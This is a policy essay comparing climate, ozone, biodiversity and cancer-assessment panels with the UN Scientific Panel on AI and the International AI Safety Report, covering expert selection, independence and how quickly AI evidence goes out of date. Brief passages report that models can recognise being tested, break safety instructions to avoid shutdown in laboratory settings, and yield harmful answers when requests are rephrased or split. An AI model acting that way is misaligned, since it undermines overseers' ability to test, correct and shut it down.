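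The technology panel and its committees included engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. They had an obvious stake in its findings, but they also knew which substitutes worked in a refrigerator or an asthma inhaler. Scientists didn't have to rely on companies to track the state of the ozone layer, because they could sample the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, another group traced much of the increase to eastern China.

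The ozone panels deserve only part of the credit. The CFC industry was fairly concentrated, and its largest producer, DuPont, which expected to sell the replacements, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The panels contributed by regularly supplying findings to people who had a decision to make and a simple way to make it. The UN Panel also reports regularly, but the Global Dialogue that receives its reports has no limits to adjust.

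### What the biodiversity panel changed

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. They kept much of the IPCC's design, in which governments set each report's scope and experts write it, but made it more flexible. IPBES accepts requests for topics and has written separate reports on pollinators, land degradation and invasive species. According to Pouget and colleagues, it forms and dissolves its working groups as needed, whereas the IPCC's are fixed. Oweke says an IPBES cycle takes three years, compared with six or seven for the IPCC.

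IPBES's approval process may not be any easier than the IPCC's. Pouget and colleagues describe it as typically less detailed, but both bodies' rules define approval as line-by-line discussion and agreement, in almost the same words. IPBES probably saves time because its subjects are narrower.

IPBES made a bigger change to the evidence it uses. Much of the knowledge about a forest or a fishery is held by Indigenous people, farmers and fishers, and is not in any journal. Under an approach that its members adopted in 2017, IPBES holds workshops with these communities while authors are planning a report and again once they have a draft. Authors are supposed to get the communities' free, prior and informed consent before using their knowledge, and to let them check the result. IPBES had already tried parts of this approach for its 2016 report on pollinators, when its authors met Indigenous and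 local experts in Panama.

Indigenous and local knowledge is hard to weigh as evidence. A honey hunter's account of declining bees has no sample size, and an author who takes it out of its setting may misread it. But it can cover places and decades for which no survey exists. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES reported that 72% of the indicators used by Indigenous peoples and local communities showed nature getting worse. This agreed with the scientific surveys, which makes both kinds of evidence more convincing because their weaknesses are different.

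People who use AI also have local knowledge of it. An Amharic speaker may notice that a chatbot's safeguards fail in that language long before researchers publish a test of it, and a nurse may see how colleagues really use a diagnostic tool. An AI panel could hold workshops with such people at the planning and drafting stages, as IPBES does. They would know less about what an unreleased model can do, since they have never used it.

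### Glyphosate, one chemical with two verdicts

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of WHO, classified the common weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a joint meeting of pesticide experts from WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) appeared to contradict this when it concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet".

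IARC judges *hazard*, which is whether something can cause cancer at some dose and by some route. The joint meeting judged *risk*, in this case how likely glyphosate was to cause cancer in the amounts people eat. A substance can be a hazard to a farm worker who sprays it every week and pose almost no risk to someone who eats bread made from the crop.

IARC convened 17 experts from 11 countries, who assessed each type of evidence on glyphosate separately. They found limited evidence of cancer in humans, mostly from studies of people who had worked with it, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. They also found strong evidence that it could damage cells in ways that might lead to cancer. Under IARC's published rules, limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals normally put a substance in the "probable" category. IARC's categories describe the strength of the evidence,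 not how dangerous a substance is, which is why processed meat and tobacco are both in the top category.

The joint meeting, which focused on dose, could not rule out that glyphosate caused cancer in mice at very high doses, but saw no sign of this in rodents at doses relevant to humans. It kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person.

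The difference between hazard and risk, which WHO explained at the time, accounts for only part of the disagreement. The two groups also used different evidence, since IARC relies on publicly available studies, whereas the joint meeting also used unpublished ones that manufacturers had submitted. Experts also disagreed about the hazard itself. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority had considered the same question as IARC and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

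Because of IARC's hazard finding, California added glyphosate to its official list of cancer-causing chemicals in 2017, and thousands of people with cancer sued the manufacturer.

AI panels could easily end up in the same position. Suppose one body tests a model with its safeguards off and reports that it can break into a company's network. Another tests the product on sale, with safeguards and monitoring in place, and reports that such attacks are unlikely. Both could be correct, but ministers would have two reports that seem to conflict. The UN Panel and the Safety Report both cover loss of human control, so they may be the first to have this problem. Each report should state near the top whether it is judging what a model can do or what is likely to happen, and what evidence it leaves out. If two reports seem to conflict, the two groups should explain why in a joint note as soon as the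 second report appears.

### How different is AI?

People who doubt that a review of AI can learn from these panels usually raise four objections, some stronger than others: much of the evidence is private, a few companies hold it, the technology changes in months, and there is little theory to go on.

Scientific panels faced the problem of private evidence before AI. The glyphosate meeting could rely partly on unpublished company studies because a manufacturer that wants to sell a pesticide generally has to give regulators its safety data. AI developers mostly have no such obligation. METR saw the records of the July 2026 incident because OpenAI invited it in. A more unusual difficulty is that much of the important public research on AI is never peer reviewed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that the Safety Report lets its authors choose sources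 by their originality, their impact, and how open they are about methods and limitations. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of authors matter more.

Having only a few companies to deal with can help, as it did with CFCs. However, DuPont could expect to make money from the replacements, while an AI developer has no safer product that would earn as much as its best model. Scientists could also measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but before that they need the developer's agreement or a law requiring access.

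The objection about speed is correct for the IPCC, whose minimum review periods alone add up to 22 weeks, not counting time for revisions. There is also a lot of AI research to review. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, according to Bommasani, while the IPCC's physical science volume covered 14,000 publications for a whole cycle. But some panels are much faster. After months of preparation, IARC's experts classified glyphosate and four other pesticides at a meeting of about a week, because they had a narrow question and fixed rules.

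Glyphosate is the same molecule it was in 2015, but AI developers keep replacing their models. Even a fast AI panel should therefore say which models each finding covers and what new result would make the panel reconsider that finding.

The lack of theory is the most serious of the four. Physicists knew in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and chemists had worked out by 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone. AI has no counterpart to the ozone-depletion potential. Nobody can calculate from a model's test scores how much harm it would do, and the scores are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested. This limits how much of the IPCC's confidence language an AI panel can use. The panel can say how strong the evidence is and how far its experts agree, but calling a disaster "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%, would usually claim more than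 anyone knows.

IARC often has to judge whether a substance causes cancer before anyone fully understands how it might do so. Its experts grade each stream of evidence separately, then combine the grades using a rule they publish in advance. An AI panel could do the same with laboratory tests, trials with human users, records of real incidents and studies of what happens inside a model. People would still argue about the rule, but they could see how the panel reached its conclusion.

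| Feature | Where it comes from | Does it transfer to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Published review comments and replies | IPCC | Yes, except for comments that reveal confidential or dangerous details |
| Standard confidence terms | IPCC | Yes for strength of evidence and agreement, but rarely for numerical probabilities |
| Line-by-line approval by consensus | IPCC, IPBES | Poorly, because a few governments could hold up an annual report |
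| Cycle of six or seven years | IPCC | No, since the models would be long out of date |
| Regular reports tied to rules that members can adjust | Ozone panels | Yes in principle, but governments have not yet agreed on any such rules for frontier models |
| One scale for comparing harm | Ozone panels | No, because nobody can yet calculate harm from test scores |
| Measurement without companies' permission | Ozone panels | Only for models that are already on sale or free to download |
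| Industry engineers among the experts | Ozone panels | Yes for technical questions, if they declare their interests |
| Subjects on request, with temporary teams | IPBES | Yes, especially for short reports |
| Workshops with people who have local knowledge | IPBES | Yes for the effects of AI in use, but much less for unreleased models |
| Separate judgements of hazard and risk | IARC and the FAO/WHO meeting | Yes, if each report states which one it is judging |
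| Published rule for combining kinds of evidence | IARC | Yes, though experts would first have to agree on the rule |
| Safety studies that companies must hand over | FAO/WHO meeting | Only where national law requires it |

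## Choosing the experts and protecting their independence

Whoever chooses the experts for a scientific panel can bias its findings without editing the report, by picking people who already lean toward particular conclusions.

### Who picks the scientists

Governments can nominate experts. This gives them a stake in the result, and they may know good people whom a selector in New York does not. But a ministry may send a dependable official instead of an independent-minded scientist, and a nominee who wants another appointment has a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry. The IPCC reduces these risks by leaving the final choice of authors to its scientific leaders.

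An open call lets anyone apply, including people whose governments would never nominate them. The officials who review the applications then choose the experts. Unless they explain their choices, outsiders can't tell whether the selection was fair.

A chair can put a team together quickly and make sure its members' skills fit. But chairs tend to pick people whose work they know, which can leave out whole schools of thought, and whoever appoints the chair indirectly influences every later choice.

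National academies of science are usually more independent of ministers and have long practice in judging scientific merit. They can elect a panel or propose names for one, as they do for the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies. However, academies mostly honour long careers, and younger people who work for companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. Panels chosen this way can also still be accused of bias. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* acknowledges that such allegations can undermine a report however competent the panel is.

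### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN chose its experts through both an open call and government nominations. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by region and gender. The Secretary-General also had to consider governments' nominees and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. UN employees could not serve, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

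Applications opened on 25 September 2025 and closed on 31 October. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English, and covered fields from robotics to international law. The post is unpaid and takes a lot of time, which favours people whose employers can spare them. Yoshua Bengio told governments in June 2026 that most members were attending two or three meetings a week, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

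The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, so roughly one in 65 got a seat. António Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the telecommunications agency ITU, the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The open call lists the selection criteria but not their weights, so rejected candidates can't tell which criterion was decisive.

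The 19 women and 21 men on the UN Panel come from all five UN regions and have 37 nationalities between them. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The limit on members per country is based on nationality, so a country's member may work elsewhere. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least eight members hold posts at American universities, although only two are US nationals. Four of the eight African members teach in Europe or North America, though they may still know their home countries well. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso.

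The General Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the UN Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that she also objected to a "nontransparent" selection and to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine supported the UN Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated.

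Governments voted on all 40 names together. This stopped them from blocking individual scientists, but it also meant that Ukraine could not vote against one expert without withholding support from the other 39.

The members serve until 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The resolution also allows up to three vice-chairs.

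Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. However, the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify which interests should disqualify a candidate, or require members to step aside when a subject involves their interests.

### The Safety Report's chair has the last word

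The Safety Report gives its chair much more power. The British government commissioned Bengio for the role, according to its *International AI Safety Report* notice. The rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording.

Under those rules, governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If the advisers cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues limit the advisers to "technical feedback only". Governments can therefore see the text early and dispute it, but they do not control it.

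Companies have a similar role. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, but none of the writers lists a frontier developer as their employer.

Britain has more influence over the report than the other governments. It chose the chair, and its AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat, which under the 2024 rules advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers. Even if Britain never uses this position to steer the report, a government that dislikes the findings can cite it as a reason to doubt them.

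### A compromise that governments did not adopt

Morse, Trager and Lall wrote their proposal in April 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating the UN Panel's design. They wanted to give governments a say in the report without letting them draft it.

Under their plan, the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three years. Each region would have some guaranteed seats, and by convention the leading AI countries would always be members. UN officials would draw up a list of 15 to 20 experts for the council to approve. These experts would write the annual report, which the council would then approve. Current employees of companies or governments could not serve as experts, nor could anyone earning significant consulting fees from them, but former employees could.

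Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would gather the evidence. Up to three people in each group could have ties to industry. Companies and civil society would have their own advisory councils, which could comment on drafts but add a footnote only if all their members agreed.

| | UN Panel | Safety Report | Morse and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Chair appoints the writers, governments nominate advisers | UN officials recommend, a council of 40 states approves |
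| Governments' power over the text | None | Their nominees comment and can record dissent | Two-thirds of the council can amend it, and any member can add a footnote |
| People who work for AI companies | Can be full members, up to two per company | Can review drafts | Can join working groups, but not the committee that writes the report |

The plan's best feature is that it involves company experts in the evidence but not in the final wording. Its weak point is the two-thirds vote. If the council's 40 seats were divided in proportion to UN membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28, and 27 votes would be enough to rewrite a finding. Guaranteed seats for each region might not prevent this. Another drawback is that the ban on government employees would probably exclude Qinghua Lu, who works for Australia's national science agency.

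Governments kept the list drawn up by UN officials but dropped the council and the ban. They could not agree on detailed principles, and the resolution they adopted does not explain how the UN Panel should make its rules of procedure, as the former negotiator Oweke wrote in June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. At the UN Panel, the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write and administer them for 40 experts who mostly meet online and are mostly unfamiliar with the UN. Oweke thinks governments will trust the UN Panel only if it is open about how it writes and applies its rules. Britain had already urged the members in February to publish their procedures.

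Oweke also reports that governments wanted to protect the UN Panel from the rest of the UN, where agencies compete for mandates and donors. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The three bodies that reviewed the candidates therefore also support the experts who were appointed. The UN Panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

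### Experts who work for AI companies

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works for Microsoft, Joëlle Barral for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. The limit of two members per affiliation does not cap the industry's total share, since 20 companies could in theory fill every seat.

An employee may find it hard to sign a finding that would cost their employer money, and Oweke notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. In June the European Union asked how the UN Panel handles such conflicts. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. These measures help keep outsiders from interfering, but they would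 not by themselves stop a member from drafting a passage about their own employer.

Morse and colleagues credit industry professionals with "unparalleled information" on what AI can do and how risky it is. That is a better reason to consult company experts than to give them seats, even though four of them could not outvote the other 36 members. The European Union (2025) is stricter about its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of every AI provider. That seems the better rule for a body that has to judge how companies manage risk. If company employees do serve, they should at least leave the room when the panel discusses their employer.

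Outsiders also need to see the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found that the UN Panel's first report included no declarations of individual members' interests. By comparison, they note, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declaration forms, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a committee review them. They want the UN Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. Dignum was an early supporter of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that first proposed it.

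### Experts from states that restrict speech

Ukraine complained about Andrei Neznamov, who chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Its delegate described the Russian nominee as managing a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov's listed post is narrower, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, but the Russian state does control the bank.

Serving "in a personal capacity" may mean little to an expert who could lose their job, or worse, for signing a finding that their government dislikes. A disclosure form won't reveal this pressure, because nobody has to put the threat in writing.

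Excluding everyone from such countries would have serious drawbacks, though. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes Chinese developers' open models as important and the two Chinese members as a sign of their country's engagement. Without those members, the UN Panel would know less about the models and would find it harder to win China's acceptance. A ban by nationality would also be a poor way to identify experts at risk of government pressure. Hoda Heidari, the Iranian member, works at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Ressa comes from an electoral democracy, but she told the General Assembly that her government had once been trying to jail her.

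Good procedure protects experts' independence better than a ban does. According to Bengio, no member can veto the majority's view, so an expert under pressure can stay silent without blocking a finding. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations, but records that name the speakers would let a government check what its citizens had said. The UN Panel could publish the arguments without naming who made them.

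### One person leading both assessments

Like Bengio, UN Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on the Safety Report, as senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Mila, which Bengio founded and which helps run the Safety Report, says that several members of its community contributed to the UN Panel's first report.

Tucker and colleagues complain that this first report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already do, an order that matches the research interests of some of the UN Panel's best-known members. They object that the UN Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the order reflects the evidence or the membership, but they don't doubt anyone's integrity. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* goes further and argues that warnings of existential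 risk, such as Bengio's, serve as free advertising for the industry. The warnings may have that effect, but this has no bearing on whether they are correct.

In Bengio's defence, the other members elected him, and he shares the post with someone from a very different field. He also has less power at the UN than over the Safety Report. At the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, he acknowledged that he and Ressa are active in policy debates elsewhere. He argued that the UN Panel keeps evidence apart from preferences because mixing them distorts the truth. This is a fair answer to the worry that the co-chairs will slip recommendations into the text, but it doesn't address the complaint about ranking, because deciding which risks deserve the most space is partly a question of values.

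The Carnegie Endowment favoured separate organisations for the two reports, partly to protect the speed, focus and independence of the advanced AI report. Having the same person lead both brings back some of the same risk. The simplest remedy would be to appoint a different chair for a future edition of the Safety Report, but it would then lose the world's most cited computer scientist, whose name probably attracts readers. Until then, both bodies could list everyone who worked on both reports and explain how each chose its topics.

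### Signs of capture

A panel is captured when its donors, or the companies or governments it is supposed to judge, start to steer it. Outsiders rarely see this happen, but they can check for several signs.

- **Undisclosed interests.** Look for a declaration from each member and a record of who stepped aside, and when.
- **Vague funding.** The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public. Tucker and colleagues found that the first report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions.
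- **Unnamed drafters.** In June, Britain asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting. A panel should be able to answer this with a list of names and tasks.
- **Borrowed evidence.** The first report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that it relies heavily on developers' evidence itself. If that share grows and the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for bias, companies are shaping the findings without needing a seat.
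- **No dissent.** Any member could have recorded a disagreement at the end of the first report, but nobody did. That is unremarkable for a short first report. If it happens year after year on subjects that divide the field, members are probably keeping quiet or bargaining their disagreements away.
- **Critics who disappear.** All 40 terms end on the same day in 2029, and the resolution does not settle whether members can serve again. Those who hope to return have a reason not to annoy whoever draws up the next list. If the members who wrote the most uncomfortable passages are missing from it, the Secretary-General should have to explain why. Staggered terms would make such a purge easier to spot, and the panel would not lose all its experience at once.

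## Writing and approving an assessment that keeps up with AI

Once appointed, a panel's experts have to decide what to cover, read the evidence, write a draft, answer reviewers and report to ministers while the findings are still true. The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues followed a different process from the Preliminary Report (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which plans a full report for 2027.

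### From scope to sign-off

| Stage | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Preliminary Report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks in seven domains, from AI science to child safety |
| Evidence cut-off | Before December 2025 | None given, though figures run to spring 2026 |
| Drafting | Over 30 writers, about a year from the start of planning | 40 members, about three months from their first meeting |
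| Outside review | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society | Wider consultation to follow |
| Uncertainty | Evidence gaps in every section, plus forecasts and scenarios | One list of seven evidence gaps |
| Sign-off | The chair | "Broad consensus" of the members |
| Delivery | AI summit in India | Global Dialogue in Geneva |

The UN Panel's wide scope leaves less room for detail. Its Preliminary Report covers the whole economy in under two pages, while the Safety Report has seven on cyberattacks alone. An agriculture minister will find more in the UN's report, but an official who protects power stations will need the Safety Report.

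Readers can tell from a fixed cut-off date what the writers could not have known. The UN Panel had no cut-off, so it could include security research from April and May 2026, but it also mixed evidence of different ages. It reports that AI agents beat human researchers at AI research tasks of up to two hours, with lower success rates on eight-hour tasks, and warns that models have improved since those tests. A date beside each result would have been more useful.

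The two reports differ most in how they were reviewed. Outside specialists read early drafts of the Safety Report, and the other reviewers then commented on a full draft. The UN Panel held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online, and left wider consultation for later. Some slips suggest that the Panel's report needed another reader. Its summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the economics section says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The text describes one forecast as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth itself. The Safety Report also has slips, giving the size of its writing team as over 30 people in one place and over 100 in another. These mistakes do not change any conclusions, but an economist who notices them may trust the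 rest less.

Unlike the IPCC, neither team needed governments to approve its text. A chair can settle a dispute over wording in an afternoon, but the UN Panel's forty members need more time or vaguer wording to agree, and they had little time.

### What each report concluded

Both teams found rapid progress. According to the UN Panel, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Bengio and colleagues put more emphasis on how uneven the abilities are. For example, models that answer expert-level science questions can still fail to count the objects in a picture.

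In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues think that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically, and they include four scenarios from the OECD. The UN Panel lists developments for the short, medium and long term, ending with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration", but gives no dates or probabilities. The Safety Report is more useful to planners here because it includes the possibility of a slowdown.

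The later report had much stronger evidence on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By July, the UN Panel could describe what happened when developers gave Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems to defenders. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

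The reports' findings on loss of control can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Bengio and colleagues look at what today's models can do, and conclude that they lack the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it, although they are improving in relevant areas. The UN Panel looks at what developers can guarantee, and stresses that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

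The UN Panel is less careful about the evidence on deception. In one section, it says that deception by AI models is "increasingly observed in practice", but cites only a 2024 survey. Its summary gives the example of models breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown, but only in laboratory settings.

The UN Panel covers harms that the Safety Report mostly leaves out. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

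On safeguards, Bengio and colleagues mainly assess technical measures. Harmful answers have become harder to get out of a model, but users sometimes still get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, so layering several safeguards should be more effective. The UN Panel looks more at institutions. It counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and finds that people rarely measure whether they work.

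Neither report is supposed to prescribe policy. The Safety Report mostly avoids doing so, but the UN Panel writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. That may be good advice, but a UN body recommending a bigger role for the UN should at least compare the alternatives in some detail.

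Agreement between the two reports is not always independent confirmation, because the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points. One of these is the "evidence dilemma": governments may adopt poor measures if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof.

### Five days before Geneva

The UN Panel had to report in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and it published its report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) announced that the findings would be presented to governments there and that over 30 of the Panel's 40 members would attend. Delegates could therefore question the scientists in person, which matters most to countries with few AI specialists of their own. Fudan University argues that the report itself also helps countries that lack computing power, data and testing capacity, because it gives them a shared set of evidence.

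Five days gave ministries little time to read the report, consult their own experts and prepare questions. Many delegations probably relied on the summary or on UN officials' statements about the report, some of which were exaggerated. The press release calls the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although the Safety Report had already appeared twice, with advisers from about 30 countries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the report's findings on inequality were now "independently verified", but the UN Panel had reviewed published evidence, much of it from developers, without verifying any of it.

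At the launch, António Guterres urged governments not to wait, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Politicians can reasonably call for action while scientists describe the evidence, as long as the audience can tell the two apart.

In turn, the UN Panel promises to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and says it is ready to take on new tasks from governments. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

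### How quickly the evidence ages

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a correct finding can go out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

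Suppose a panel had stopped collecting evidence at the end of March and published in the summer. That autumn, ministers would have read that the best models failed almost completely at a test that people could solve. They might reasonably have concluded that AI agents could not cope with unfamiliar problems, and that rules for them could wait for next year's report. The sentence would have been accurate when the panel wrote it and badly misleading by November. (Neither of the two real reports used this test.)

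One test can be unusual, but a broader trend points the same way. The UN Panel cites research that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the growth that a report misses is:

growth since cut-off = 2^(months since cut-off ÷ doubling time in months)

If a yearly report comes out two months after its evidence cut-off, its newest evidence is two months old at publication and 14 months old by the time the next report appears. With a new publication every four months and the same delay, the newest evidence would never be more than six months old.

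| Age of evidence | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if tasks double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |

Publishing more often therefore helps far more than writing faster. The same formula suggests that giving governments an extra month to read the UN Panel's report would mean the report misses another 10% to 19% of growth, which seems worth it.

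An assessment needs to give each result's date, success rate and test setup, because a date alone does not make the result clear. In October 2025 the UK government published the first Key Update, a short supplement to the Safety Report, which said that agents could complete tasks over two hours long half the time. Four months later, the Safety Report said that agents could reliably complete tasks about half an hour long. A minister who compared the two lengths without the success rates could think that AI had got worse.

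### Ways of keeping up

The Key Updates are the simplest remedy. Yoshua Bengio writes in the first one that AI moves too quickly for "a single yearly publication to keep pace". That update covers only subjects that had changed a lot since January 2025, mainly capabilities and their implications for several risks. It still has room for caveats, such as a study in which reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. But readers have to work out which parts of the main report still hold, so each update could open with a list of the findings it replaces.

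The UN Panel's thematic briefs serve a similar purpose. In July, the Panel's examples of future subjects included the environment, child safety and financial markets. After the attack on Hugging Face that month, it published its first brief on loss of control instead, so it can evidently change its plans in response to events.

A panel could decide in advance what should prompt an update. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who generally preferred this to a fixed calendar alone. The paper's possible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of an important assumption. It also suggests recording each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the experts are. For ARC-AGI-3, the entry might have read, "Frontier models score under 1%, as of March 2026, standard setup. Review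 if any model passes 20%." Someone checking the record would have known to warn ministers well before the next annual report.

Keeping an assessment up to date requires someone to watch for new results, which is the argument for a standing group of experts. The UN Panel is already such a group, but its members are unpaid and have other jobs. A few paid staff could monitor new results and bring the important ones to the members, who would decide whether a finding should change. Without such staff, the updates are likely to stop in the busiest months, when readers need them most.

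**Forecasts** help because a rule that ministers propose today may take effect in two years. The Safety Report includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, as well as the OECD's scenarios. However, experts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. The UN Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. A set of scenarios that runs from stagnation to acceleration is unlikely to be wrong, but a minister can't use it to decide which future to prepare for. Panels should attach probabilities where they can, and publish their old forecasts alongside the actual outcomes.

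The most ambitious remedy is to combine risk models from independent teams. A risk model breaks a danger into steps and estimates each one. For cyberattacks, a very simple version would be:

expected yearly damage = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

AI could raise any of the three numbers. Suppose one team's model estimates damage of $1 billion a year and another's estimates $10 billion, but in both, faster software repairs would prevent more damage than staff training. A minister could act on that ranking without knowing which total is right. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement may matter more than absolute accuracy, and that the panel can learn from disagreements between models which assumptions matter most.

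Weather forecasters go further and average several models, giving more weight to those with better records. Nobody can do this yet for AI catastrophes, because none has happened to test the models against. Teams could also agree for bad reasons, such as relying on the same benchmarks or using the same language model in place of scarce human experts. The estimated total risk may also be too low, because each model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong. For now, combined models are useful for comparing precautions but can't reliably show that a risk is acceptable.

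### Consensus or a spread of views

The UN Panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. Tucker and colleagues complain that its report plays down the disagreements. They want the Panel to set out competing positions with the evidence for each, say how strong that evidence is, and explain how much agreement counts as a consensus.

They are right about most of the report, but the UN Panel did better on the economy. It gives forecasts of AI's effect that range from less than 1% on productivity over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, who disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI and much less about how fast AI would advance. A finance minister can see from this what to find out next, which would not have been possible from a single agreed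 figure.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they object that the UN Panel treats existing rules as inadequate and so risks pushing states into improvised action. The UN Panel writes that most of the necessary instruments already exist. Their example of improvised action, a US directive in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, also came before the Panel's report was published.

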